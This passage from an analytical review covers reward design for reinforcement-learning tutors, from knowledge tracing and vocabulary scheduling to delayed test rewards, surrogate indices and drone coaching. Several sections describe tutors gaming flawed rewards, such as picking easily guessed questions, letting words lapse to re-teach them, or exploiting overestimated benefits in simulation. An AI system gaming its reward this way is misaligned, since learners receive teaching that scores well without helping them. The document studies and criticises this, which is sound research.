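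These goals can lead to opposite choices. For example, a tutor might have time for one more problem when the estimate is 0.90 for adding fractions and 0.36 for comparing them. Both skills have the parameters in the table.

A tutor rewarded for raising its estimate of a skill above 95% will set an addition problem. A correct answer, which has a probability of 88.5%, would raise the estimate for addition to 97% and earn the reward, whereas no single answer can raise the estimate for comparison above 95%. If the tutor is instead rewarded for skills learned, it will set a comparison problem, because that adds an expected 0.064 of a skill, compared with 0.01 for the addition problem.

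The tutor earns the threshold reward mostly by confirming what the child already knows. It would earn the point even for an addition question that taught nothing. Confirmation is useful because a tutor that moves on too early leaves gaps, but when time is short, this reward favours nearly finished skills over the ones that need the most work.

Rewarding skills learned has a different weakness. A child who keeps answering comparison problems wrongly may lack some earlier skill and be learning nothing, but the model still includes a 10% chance of learning the skill on every attempt. With these parameters, Van de Sande's formula gives an estimate that settles at about 0.11 for a learner who never answers correctly. The skill therefore appears to offer more room for improvement than any other, and the tutor will keep drilling it. A threshold tutor would have moved on to something within the child's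 reach.

### Atkinson's three states

Like the simulated course described earlier, Bayesian knowledge tracing has no forgetting, so neither reward gives the tutor a reason to space its reviews.

Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, gives the full model behind the German vocabulary experiment mentioned earlier, and this model does allow for forgetting. Each word is in one of three states: permanently known (P), temporarily known (T) or unknown (U). The learner always translates a word correctly in P and T, and never in U. When the tutor asks for a word and then shows the translation, the word can change state with these probabilities:

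| From | To P | To T | To U |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | x | 1 − x | 0 |
| U | y | z | 1 − y − z |

A temporarily known word also drops back to unknown with probability f whenever the learner gets a different word wrong. A fifth parameter is the probability that the learner knew a word before the lesson.

The tutor's objective counts only the words in state P at the end of the lesson, on the assumption that the learner will have forgotten every temporary word by the test a week later. The program planned only one step ahead. From the words on display it chose the one with the highest probability of moving into P, which is

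Pr(T) × x + Pr(U) × y

where Pr(T) and Pr(U) are the probabilities that the word is now in each state.

A reward for correct answers would treat P and T alike, since the learner gets both right. Atkinson's model can distinguish them by using the history of errors. Suppose a word is equally likely to be in P or T, and f is 10%. If the learner gets ten other words wrong, a word in T has a 35% chance of still being remembered, so a correct answer after that raises the probability of P from 50% to 74%. A correct answer given immediately would leave it at 50%. A delayed question is therefore more informative, as well as better practice.

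Atkinson tested the policy on 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German. They had 84 words to learn in 336 trials over about two hours, and took an unassisted test a week later.

| Who or what chose the words | Correct a week later |
|---|---|
| Model with separate parameters for each word | 79% |
| The student | 58% |
| Model with the same parameters for every word | 54% |
| Random order | 38% |

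During the lesson the ranking was the exact reverse, with the random group doing best. This was partly because the better policies kept choosing words the students hadn't mastered, so those students were scored on harder words.

The model's details also mattered a lot. The most effective version used 420 parameters, five for each word, which Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study of the same list. With a single set of five parameters for all words, the model did no better than students who chose for themselves. These results come from a delayed test of the students, so they don't depend on the model's estimates of what they had learned.

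### Paying for a longer half-life

Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, describe a vocabulary tutor with a more gradual model of forgetting. Each word has a *half-life*, h, which is the time it takes for the learner's probability of recalling it to fall to 50%. If Δt is the time since the learner last saw the word, the probability of recall is

p = 2^(−Δt/h)

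With a half-life of four days, recall is 50% after four days and 25% after eight. Each time the tutor presents a word, it earns

r = (1 − p) + β(h_after − h_before)

The first part of the reward is the gain from acquiring the word. Zhai and colleagues assume that recall is perfect right after the interaction, so the tutor earns close to a full point for a word the learner has never seen and nothing for one the learner still remembers perfectly. The second part is the increase in the word's half-life. They tuned the weight β by trying different values.

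If a word's half-life changes only when the tutor presents it, the half-life gains over a course sum to the final half-life minus the starting one, which is a sensible measure of lasting memory. The acquisition part, however, rewards restoring recall without penalizing its loss. A word whose recall falls to 10% between reviews yields a reward of 0.9 at every review, while a word that the learner keeps fresh yields almost nothing after the first lesson. On its own, this part would reward a tutor for letting words lapse and teaching them again.

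The half-life part of the reward is also flawed, because it measures days added to the half-life rather than improvement in recall. Lengthening a half-life from 14 to 28 days raises recall four weeks later from 25% to 50%. Lengthening it from 100 to 200 days raises recall only from 82% to 91%, but brings about seven times the reward. Depending on how the simulated learner's memory responds, the tutor could score well by drilling words the learner already remembers reliably.

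Zhai and colleagues also replace the usual discount factor with the estimated probability that the learner keeps going:

Q(s, a) = r + p_stay × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that the tutor can expect after taking action a in state s, and E[Q(s′, a′)] is the total it can expect from the next step on if the learner is still there. Suppose a hard word earns 1 point now with a 90% chance that the learner stays, and an easy word earns 0.5 with a 99% chance. If the rest of the course is worth 20 points, the hard word is worth 1 + 18 = 19 and the easy one 0.5 + 19.8 = 20.3. If only 2 points remain, the hard word is worth 2.8 and the easy one 2.48. This reward therefore favors easier words while much of the course remains and harder words near the end. In simulation, the trained tutor did start with easier words and raise the difficulty over time, and it gave weaker learners easier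 words and more review.

### How Zhai and colleagues tested it

The data came from MaiMemo, a Chinese-language vocabulary app with more than two million daily users, and one of the four authors, Junyao Ye, works for the company. The dataset has more than 23 million records from 33,700 people studying English vocabulary for a graduate entrance exam. Its strength is that the app showed them words in random order, so the records cover many sequences that a sensible scheduler would never produce. Its weakness is that "recall" means the learner tapped a button to say they knew the word.

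Zhai and colleagues trained and tested the new tutor on simulated learners, and none of these 33,700 people studied with it. They used data from half of the people to build a simulated learner for training, and data from another 40% to build a second one for testing. In the test, 1,000 simulated learners had 28 days to learn 1,000 words, at 150 interactions a day. With the new tutor, 31.1% of them finished the course, compared with 11.2% with the best competing scheduler, and the average exam score was 55.9%, compared with 22.4%. The simulator also generated the exam answers, drawing them from its own estimates of recall.

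Testing on a second simulator guards against a tutor that exploits chance features of the first sample of learners. But the two simulators share the design, the app, the self-reported recall and the assumption of perfect memory after each interaction, so the test doesn't guard against errors that come from these. The large gains show that the tutor does well on its reward if learners behave as modelled.

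Zhai and colleagues also removed parts of the tutor to see what each contributed. One result is consistent with the flaw in the acquisition reward. Without the half-life part, the tutor had introduced 326 words to one simulated learner by day 7, compared with 288 for the full version. But it then had to go back over forgotten words, so by the end it had covered 691 words, compared with 781. The learner scored 51.8 on the exam instead of 63.2.

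Removing the engagement estimate caused the biggest loss, which Zhai and colleagues take as evidence that modelling engagement is critical. That conclusion is less secure because they replaced the estimate with a fixed discount factor of 0.99. At 150 interactions a day, this shrinks a reward one day away to 22% of its value and a reward one week away to almost nothing. By contrast, a completion rate of 31% over the whole course corresponds to an average staying probability of about 0.9997 per interaction. The full tutor could therefore plan over weeks, while the reduced version could barely plan a day ahead. This shorter planning horizon may account for much of the loss.

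### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose the fractions tutor earns a reward for any rise in the estimate from Bayesian knowledge tracing. Some of its multiple-choice questions have such silly wrong options that a child who knows nothing about fractions still gets them right 80% of the time. These questions also teach nothing. Yet the model applies the same 30% guess rate to them as to every other question on the skill.

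For a child with a 36% chance of knowing the skill, one of these questions raises the estimate to 0.60 on average, a gain of 0.24. An ordinary question, which does teach, raises it by 0.064. The useless question gives nearly four times the reward, so a tutor that learns from experience with real children will end up choosing it. A child who knows nothing has a 51% chance of getting three such questions right in a row, which is enough to raise the estimate past the 95% threshold.

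The designer could give every question its own guess rate, as some versions of the model do. This helps, but the rates are still estimates, and the tutor will favour the questions whose guess rates are most underestimated. Overestimating the learning rate causes similar trouble. If the designer sets P(T) to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the estimated probability that a learner knows the skill settles at 54% even if they answer every question wrongly. The tutor can then earn reward just by showing problems.

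Fitting the model to data doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. Van de Sande shows that if a designer fits it to a class's average score at each attempt, different mixtures of prior knowledge and guessing produce exactly the same curve. The three settings below, which have the same slip and learning rates, are an example.

| Known at the start | Guess rate | Estimate after one correct answer | Correct answers in a row to pass 95% |
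|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 92% | 2 |
| 36% | 30% | 68% | 3 |
| 8% | 50% | 22% | 7 |

The class average alone gives a designer no grounds for choosing among them, but a tutor rewarded for mastery would stop after two problems under the first setting and seven under the last. Van de Sande finds that the ambiguity disappears when the designer fits the model to individual sequences that contain both right and wrong answers. Still, *More Accurate Student Modeling Through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities* (Baker, Corbett and Aleven, 2008) describes it as a problem for the fitting methods then in use. According to *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021), comparatively little work examines how well such models estimate mastery from a handful of answers or determine when practice should stop, which this kind of reward requires them to do.

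A tutor trained in simulation exploits errors in the estimated benefit of each activity. It can't find questions that are easier to guess than the model assumes, because the simulated learner follows the model and guesses every question correctly 30% of the time. Suppose that 100 activities each have a 10% chance of teaching the skill, and that the designer has estimated each chance from limited data with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 17.5%. The tutor will pick that activity, and the simulation will predict 75% more learning than the activity delivers. This happens even when the training works correctly, because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favors overestimates, and a more thorough search finds bigger ones.

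In *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, Zainal Azhar, Segal and Gal built a simulated learner from the records of a large English-test course. Their program gave a value of zero to any action that no student had taken in a given situation. In ten situations, the trained policy chose an untried action because every action that students had taken led to a negative or zero reward. A very large penalty for untried actions stopped this with almost no effect on the predicted reward.

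The same tutor also preferred the hardest questions because of how its reward assigned points. A correct answer added 4 points on the hardest level and 1 on the easiest, while a wrong answer subtracted 2 on the hardest and 8 on the easiest. The tutor therefore earns an average of 0.4 points per question from a student who gets 40% of the hardest questions right, but only 0.1 from one who gets 90% of the easiest right.

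In a student project for a Stanford course, Bora trained a tutoring policy whose estimated value rose by 60%, although only about 11% of its choices changed. Bora attributes the rise to overestimation. A course project is weak evidence, but designers should be suspicious when changing so few choices appears to produce such a large improvement.

### Results with people

By the end of 2018, researchers had published about 40 controlled experiments comparing a teaching policy derived from learner data with another way of ordering the material. Most of these policies came from a learner model. In 21 experiments, at least one derived policy did significantly better than every alternative, usually on a test after the teaching or in time to mastery. In four more, the benefit was limited to weaker students. Four had mixed results, ten showed no significant difference, and in one an alternative did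 better.

This is a respectable record, but derived policies won more often when teaching facts than when choosing between activities. They won 11 of the 14 experiments on vocabulary and similar lists of facts, where psychologists have good models of memory. Two of the other three used a model without forgetting. In the third, Atkinson's model lost to a newer psychological model whose parameters nobody had fitted to data. Policies that chose between activities, such as a worked example or a problem to solve, won four of ten experiments and helped only weaker students in another four.

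No derived policy beat all its competitors on material where one topic builds on another, as in most of mathematics. A model of such material needs to represent how each skill affects learning the others, and there is rarely enough data to estimate that. Students in these experiments were also mostly learning the same mathematics at school, which makes any one tutor's effect harder to see.

The derived policies were often tested against weak alternatives. Of the experiments that found a benefit, 71% compared the derived policy only with a random order or with other derived policies that had no record of success, compared with 35% of the experiments that found no benefit. Some researchers designed a policy to teach as badly as possible, to check that the order mattered at all. A random order is not always a weak alternative, because for vocabulary it spaces the repetitions fairly evenly. Benefits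 were harder to show in classrooms than in laboratories, and only 3 of 15 classroom experiments found a clear one.

In at least three of the projects with disappointing results, researchers had tested their policy in simulation on a single learner model, which predicted better results than the students achieved. Mandel and colleagues instead chose their puzzle-game tutor using importance sampling, which doesn't depend on any particular learner model being right.

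One of the three disappointed teams had built a fractions tutor for nine- to eleven-year-olds. The team tried again with the method in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), which tests each policy on several learner models. The new policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills already had a probability of mastery above 90% under Bayesian knowledge tracing. The models predicted that it would beat the existing policy by between 0.31 and 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted at least a full point. In a trial with 220 children, the new policy's group averaged 7.97 on the test and the other group averaged 8.12. The new policy's group had improved slightly more since the pretest, by 1.55 points against 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

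The researchers traced much of the failure to wrong estimates of how long problems would take. In all their models, they had assumed that each problem would take as long as it had in earlier data. But the quick problems had been quick because earlier students met them late, after a lot of practice. When the tutor put them first, children took much longer over them.

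## Rewarding results on a later test

A designer who trusts neither practice scores nor a learner model can test learners later, say a month after the lesson, and reward the tutor for the result. This is the most direct reward available. It is still a proxy, because a test of twenty questions covers only part of what a person may later need to do, but the main objections are practical. The tutor may make hundreds of decisions during a course and receive only one score per learner, a month later.

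### Raw gain and normalised gain

Learners start at different levels, so designers usually reward improvement since a pre-test. With scores between 0 and 1, there are two common ways to measure it:

raw gain = post − pre

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the learner achieved. A child who goes from 0.50 to 0.75 and a child who goes from 0.80 to 0.90 both have a normalised gain of 0.5, although their raw gains are 0.25 and 0.10. This seems fairer to strong learners, who have little room to improve, but it becomes unstable as the pre-test score approaches 1. Here is what a single question does to it on a 20-question test:

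| Right on the pre-test | One fewer right later | One more right later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 16 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 19 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 20 | undefined | impossible |

A child who has a bad day and drops from 19 right to 16 on a 20-question test gets a normalised gain of −3. If nine classmates each improve from 10 right to 15, their average gain is 0.5, but including that child lowers the average to 0.15.

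Subtracting the pre-test score changes the noise in the reward but not which policy is best, because the pre-test is over before the tutor's first decision (assuming that nobody lowers the score on purpose). If the two tests have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the raw gain is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the later score alone. Subtraction therefore reduces noise only when ρ is above 0.5. Dividing the gain by 1 − pre gives more weight in training to learners who have less left to learn. Someone who starts at 0.95 gets ten times the weight of someone who starts at 0.50.

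It is better to use the pre-test to predict the later score, and to reward the tutor for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so it never increases it.

### The cost of one number per learner

Even a good test is noisy. A child who would get 60% of similar questions right in the long run will typically score about 11 percentage points above or below that on a 20-question test by chance alone. Differences between children add much more noise.

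Suppose a designer wants to know whether one tutor is better than another by 0.1 standard deviations, which is 2 points if the standard deviation of test scores is 20 points. The usual formula for the number of learners in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.1, each tutor needs about 1,570 learners. If 40% of them never take the later test, the designer has to recruit about 2,600 for each. A pre-test that correlates 0.7 with the later test would roughly halve both numbers.

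That is what it takes to compare two finished tutors. Training one is harder, because the program has to work out which of its many actions affected the later score, which researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. If replacing a certain hint with a question raises that score by 0.01 standard deviations, a direct comparison would take about 157,000 learners for each option, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference.

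Training programs can learn from less data by pooling similar situations, but they still have to work out which actions produced the final score. *Monte Carlo* methods credit each action with all the reward that followed it and average over many lessons. This credit is right on average but noisy, because it also reflects everything else that happened. *Temporal-difference* methods adjust the estimated value of each situation towards the estimate for the next one. This is less noisy, but the test result is slow to affect the estimates for earlier situations, which are biased until it does. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues point out in *RUDDER* that delayed rewards make both problems worse.

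The delay also slows the designer down. If each revision takes a month to produce results, the designer can test about a dozen a year. Estimating a new policy's results from old records can save some of that time, though the estimates have errors.

When learners leave before the later test, the reward can favour a worse tutor. Imagine that with one tutor, half the learners would score 40% on the test and half would score 80%, but the tutor drives away four out of five of the weaker ones. Those who remain average 73%. A second tutor keeps everyone and raises every score by 5 points, so its learners average 65%. A reward that skips missing scores will favour the first tutor. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, since the extra weak learners leave too. The designer has to get the leavers to take the test or decide what value to give a missing score.

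### A tutor trained on test gains

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, trained a tutor on real learners' test results as they came in. The course taught introductory linear algebra to Amazon employees and took at most 90 minutes. Its 12 activities, each designed to last five minutes, were a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question for each of three skills. Learners took a six-question test, did the activities the tutor chose, then took the same test again. They got no feedback on the test until the end.

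Leaving out a constant, the reward for each learner was

(questions wrong before and right after) − 0.2 × (number of activities)

The tutor gained 1 point when it set each activity and lost 1.2 points for that activity after the final test, so an activity was worth setting only if it was likely to add at least a fifth of a correct answer. This arrangement encouraged the tutor to try long courses while it was still learning. Bassen and colleagues had found in simulation that this protected the earliest learners from bad teaching.

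The first part of the reward counts gains and ignores losses. If a learner gets one question newly right and another newly wrong, the tutor still gains a point. Ignoring losses was meant to disregard lucky guesses on the first test and slips on the second, and in simulation it made training faster and more consistent. However, the tutor isn't penalized for confusing learners about things they already knew.

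Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, 1,830 were randomly assigned to the trained tutor, 91 to all 12 activities in an order chosen by an instructional designer, and 66 to choosing their own path. Over the trial, the tutor cut its courses from a maximum of about ten activities to about four, while learners' gains held steady. Its learners improved significantly more than those assigned all 12 activities. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of learners who chose their own path, but more of that group dropped out, and Bassen and colleagues acknowledge that losing less motivated learners may have made the group's result look better.

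This is a good result for the tutor's efficiency, but the control groups were so small that the trial could reliably detect only differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tutor was as good as free choice.

The tutor's advantage is also odd because people in the fixed-order group did every activity that the tutor's learners did, and more, yet gained less. Bassen and colleagues think the order may have played a part. Timing may also explain the result. The two tests were about 20 minutes apart for someone who did four five-minute activities, and about an hour apart for someone who did 12, so the lessons and test questions were fresher in people's minds after the shorter course. If a reward penalizes each activity and is based on a test taken right after the course, short courses score better both because the penalty is smaller and because memories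 are fresher, and the second effect has nothing to do with lasting skill. A test a month later could tell the two explanations apart, but the trial didn't include one.

### The same total, paid sooner or later

Min Chi's research group at North Carolina State University has studied what happens when a tutor gets its reward in stages. The clearest comparison is in Shen's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, which Chi supervised. Shen worked with Deep Thought, a program that teaches undergraduates to write logic proofs. Before each problem, the tutor decides whether students solve it themselves or study a worked example. The course has six levels, and students get no help on the last problem in each, so it serves as a quiz scored from 0 to 100.

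Shen trained two policies on the records of 306 students for whom the program had made these choices at random. One policy received an immediate reward at every level, equal to the change in quiz score since the previous level. The other received a single delayed reward, equal to the difference between the first and last quiz scores. The changes from level to level add up to that difference, so without discounting, the two rewards have the same total for every student who finishes.

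The policies were nevertheless nearly opposite. The immediate-reward policy chose a worked example in 65 of the 86 situations it covered, and the delayed-reward policy chose problem solving in 48 of its 66. Shen's program had also picked different features to describe the student in each case, so timing was not the only difference. Still, the same records, with the same total reward, led to very different teaching policies, which suggests that data from a few hundred students can settle little about how to teach.

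The predicted rewards are another reason for caution. Shen's model estimated the value of the immediate-reward policy at 138 and the delayed-reward policy at 14. If the rewards stayed on the original scale, 138 is impossible, because nobody can improve by more than 100 points on a 100-point quiz. The description of the student didn't include the last quiz score, so the model may have counted the same improvement more than once.

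In the fall of 2016, Shen randomly assigned 106 students to one of the two policies or to random choices, and 94 finished. The outcome was a later class exam, taken outside the program. In the table, "faster" and "slower" refer to how quickly students responded during the first level.

| Average exam score | Immediate reward | Delayed reward | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.5 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
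| Faster students | 83.3 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| Slower students | 91.0 | 81.3 | 62.2 |

The three groups did not differ significantly overall. The policies did have significantly different effects on faster and slower students, and Shen concludes that some students are sensitive to the choice of policy while others learn regardless. The evidence for this is shaky. Each cell in the lower two rows has only 12 to 18 students, and the split could easily be chance, since it was reversed in an experiment the year before, when the faster students had seemed sensitive.

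Both policies trained on quizzes inside the program rather than on the exam, which Shen justified by a significant correlation between quiz and exam scores. The tutor also lost 300 points for each student who quit, three times the largest possible improvement. Keeping one more student in a hundred therefore raises the average reward as much as a gain of about 3 points in average progress. The penalty deals with the missing scores, but it makes the reward depend heavily on persistence.

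Chi's group has also tried to get the benefits of immediate rewards when only a final score exists. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021) trains a neural network to assign a reward to each step in an episode so that the rewards add up to the final score. The tutor then trains on these inferred rewards.

An invented example shows why this can work. One lesson with 20 hints and 10 quiz questions leads to a later score of 0.5, and another with 10 hints and 20 quiz questions leads to 0.7. If every hint contributes the same amount, and so does every quiz question, then each hint must add 0.01 and each question 0.03. If both lessons had contained 15 of each, we couldn't have worked out the two contributions from the scores. The records therefore need to include lessons with different mixes of hints and questions, which a tutor stops producing once it has settled into a routine.

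In one test, a program learned to balance a pole, and the true reward was 1 point for every step the pole stayed up. Averaged over 20 runs, the program did as well with inferred rewards as with the true ones, while a program given only the delayed total never fully solved the task. These rewards are easy to infer because the correct value is 1 point at every step, whatever the program does. In a lesson, the value of a hint may depend on what the learner tried just before it and on what comes next. The network can represent that in principle, but it needs far more data, and each learner still provides only one final score.

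### Predicting a distant test from nearer ones

A designer can also predict a late score instead of dividing it up. Economists often face the same delay, since a school can't wait twenty years to learn how smaller classes affect earnings. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of the later result.

The method starts with an older dataset that records people's early results and their eventual outcomes. The analyst uses it to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early results and background characteristics. The analyst then applies the formula to everyone in a new experiment, where only the early results are available so far, and compares the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

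Suppose past records show that a student's score six months later rises by 0.2 points for each point on a test at the end of the lesson, and by 0.6 points for each point on a test a week later. A new tutor raises the end-of-lesson score by 10 points but lowers the one-week score by 4. The index, which is the predicted six-month score, falls by 0.4 points (2.0 − 2.4), even though the tutor would look like a success on the end-of-lesson test alone.

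The estimate is right under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: in the new experiment, who gets the treatment is as good as random once the analyst accounts for background characteristics.
- *Surrogacy*: the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early results in the index.
- *Comparability*: the same early results predict the same final outcome in both sets of data.

Random assignment satisfies the first. The other two are harder to defend, and an analyst with only these two datasets cannot test them.

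Athey and colleagues could test them on a job-training programme from the 1980s, because they had nine years of employment records. They hid the later results for participants in Riverside, California, and predicted them using a formula fitted to people at three other sites. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last.

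| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was nearly right, while the simple method was off by almost a factor of two because the programme's early benefits faded. Surrogacy roughly held by then, since knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction. Comparability did not quite hold, since people in Riverside did worse than people elsewhere with the same early records, but only by about one percentage point.

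The prediction still depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. For this reason, Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several experiments. Tutor designers could contribute by following some groups of learners for a year and checking which early tests would have predicted the outcome.

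Using the index as a reward is riskier than using it to evaluate a finished programme. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who predicts purchases from clicks. This works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. They note that teaching to the test creates the same problem, and that using several different tests reduces it. Their error formula also shows that a failure of comparability does little damage when the treatment barely changes the early results, but training a tutor on the index means searching for the treatment that changes those results most.

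### Good predictors that rank teaching wrongly

A strong correlation across learners between scores on an early test and later skill is only weak evidence that the test can be used to compare teaching methods, so it is not enough reason to choose that test.

In another invented example, half of a large group learns by method A and averages 70% at the end of the lesson and 45% a month later. The other half learns by method B and averages 60% and then 55%. Within each half, differences in ability shift both of a learner's scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Across the whole group, the correlation between the two tests is 0.8, which most designers would welcome. Yet a tutor rewarded for the first test would choose method A and leave its learners 10 points worse off a month later. The correlation is high because able learners do well on both tests, but the tutor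 has no control over who is able.

Studies of human teachers offer a way to check whether this happens in practice. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for introductory calculus. All sections have the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient marker can't favour their own students. Every student must then take further courses that build on calculus, including physics and several kinds of engineering, even after doing badly at first, which largely avoids the problem of learners missing from the later results.

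Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in calculus and in later courses. On both measures, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 5% of a standard deviation. But professors who ranked higher on one measure tended to rank lower on the other (the rankings had a correlation of −0.68). The professor who ranked last for later courses was seventh best for calculus and sixth best in students' evaluations.

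The −0.68 figure makes the reversal look more certain than it is, because it comes from noisy estimates for individual professors. The underlying statistical model gives only a slightly negative covariance, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.15 and not significantly different from zero. It is safer to conclude that the academy could learn nothing useful about which professors were preparing students for later courses from how much they raised calculus grades.

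The evidence for a reversal is somewhat better when Carrell and West group professors by experience. Those with more than three years of teaching did significantly worse on the calculus measure and significantly better on the later one. Students' evaluations, by contrast, rose with current results and fell with later ones.

Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught mainly what it covered while others taught more broadly. Carrell and West also suggest that students who got a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it. In that case, the later results would partly reflect the students' reaction to poor teaching.

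Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff reached a more encouraging conclusion about test scores in a 2014 study that linked school records for more than a million American children to their tax records as adults. Children whose teachers were better at raising test scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. The children were not randomly assigned to teachers, so the evidence depends on statistical controls and on what happened when teachers moved between schools and grades. But the study is much larger than Carrell and West's, and its outcomes are closer to what people ultimately want from education.

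Both findings can be true. Teachers can raise a score by building understanding or by rehearsing what the exam will ask, and the score predicts later success to the extent that they build understanding. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff show that, across ordinary schoolteachers, building understanding mattered enough for test scores to help predict adult outcomes. But the school district was not using those scores to judge its teachers at the time. A reinforcement-learning tutor is trained only on the score, so it is likely to learn to rehearse exam questions if that is easier.

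## Rewarding what the learner could do alone

A test a month later gives one score for a whole course, but some tutors make dozens of decisions a second. For example, a coach that shares the controls of a racing drone with a learner must constantly decide how firmly to steer. One proposal is to reward the coach at each moment for how well the learner would do from then on if all help stopped. Researchers have mostly tried this with physical skills, because a program can adjust how much help it gives with them.

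### Fading help by a rule

The simplest way to prepare someone to work alone is to withdraw help gradually, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 48 people drive a simulated race car with a steering wheel that a driving program could also turn. Drivers earned a score from 0 to 100 on each run for completing the lap, going fast and staying on the track. One group trained with no help, one with full help throughout, and one with help that faded from full to none over 25 runs.

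The fading rule compared each score with a pass mark of 90. It cut the help by up to 15 points after a pass and raised it by up to 25 after a poor run. Fixed curves kept the help close to a planned decline. After a ten-minute break, everyone drove eight runs alone.

| Help during training | Score before training | Score at the end of training | Score alone, after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | about 70 | 68.0 |
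| Full | 39.2 | about 95 | 63.4 |
| Faded | 49.6 | about 85 | 86.8 |

A tutor rewarded for the training score would have chosen full help, which left drivers no better off than practising alone. Fading the help did significantly better than both. The final scores slightly exaggerate its advantage because that group happened to start higher, but it still gained 37 points, compared with about 24 and 25 for the others.

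Shen and colleagues drew the curves by hand after pilot studies. A trained policy could decide when and where to withdraw help for each learner, but its reward would need to reflect what the learner can do afterwards.

### The Value of Independence

*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a reward and a method for training on it, called Learning to Coach. It describes coaching as a game between a learner and a coach. The state has a physical part, s, such as the drone's position and speed, and a hidden part, θ, the learner's skill on a scale from 0 (beginner) to 1 (expert). Both players' actions affect the next state, including whether the learner's skill changes.

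The players have different rewards, so their interests can conflict. The learner's reward is performance on the task with whatever help the coach gives. The coach's reward, the *Value of Independence*, is the performance that the learner could expect without help:

VoI(sₜ, θₜ) = E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … ]

Here r is the task reward, such as progress through the gates. Every action a is the learner's own, and the coach's help stays at zero from time t onwards. The coach receives this quantity as its reward at every step and tries to maximise the discounted sum. If the learner passes a gate only because the coach steered, the coach therefore benefits only if the learner is left better able to continue alone.

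The formula measures what the learner could do alone starting now, so skill that will fade overnight counts as much as skill that will last, unless the designer includes forgetting in the model of how θ changes.

It also takes a lot of computation, because it describes something that doesn't happen during training. In a simulator, the designer would have to copy the situation at every step, switch off the coach in the copy, let the learner fly on alone, and repeat this to average out luck. Ten solo flights of two seconds each, at the 50 decisions a second that Wang and colleagues use, would add 1,000 simulated steps to every ordinary one. This is impossible with a real person, who can't fly on from the same moment both with and without help.

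### Sharing the controls

The coach in Learning to Coach doesn't fly the drone itself. Wang and colleagues first trained an expert program to race, and the coach decides only how much of the expert's command to mix into the learner's:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

With λ at 0 the learner has full control, and with λ at 1 the expert does. If the expert would roll at 0.8 and the learner rolls at 0.2, a λ of 0.25 produces a roll of 0.35. The coach sets separate λ values for roll and yaw 50 times a second, based on the drone's motion, the position of the next gate and the learner's skill.

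When Wang and colleagues trained the expert on success alone, it raced fast but used headings and turns that a beginner would struggle to read or copy. So they added rewards for facing the gate and penalties for excessive speed, tilt and turning.

### How the simulated learner improves

A physics simulator can calculate where a drone goes but not whether its pilot has learned anything, so Wang and colleagues added rules to model learning. The simulated learner's commands scatter around the expert's, more narrowly at higher skill levels. After a success, such as passing a gate, the learner may move up or down a skill level or stay at the same one. After a failure, such as a crash, the learner may only move up or stay at the same level.

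The probabilities reflect the assumptions that beginners gain most from success, skilled learners gain most from failure, and skill becomes harder to lose as it grows. The exact values vary randomly between training episodes so that the coach trains on different kinds of learner.

These assumptions determine the best amount of help. In an example with invented numbers, the coach can raise the chance of success from 40% to 90%.

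| Learner | Chance of moving up after success | After failure | Overall, with little help | Overall, with a lot of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 2% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Skilled | 3% | 8% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The coach should help beginners and let skilled learners fail more often. Wang and colleagues report that their trained coach gives more help to a beginner than to someone halfway up the skill scale. This shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence about how people learn, because the designers built that pattern into the simulator.

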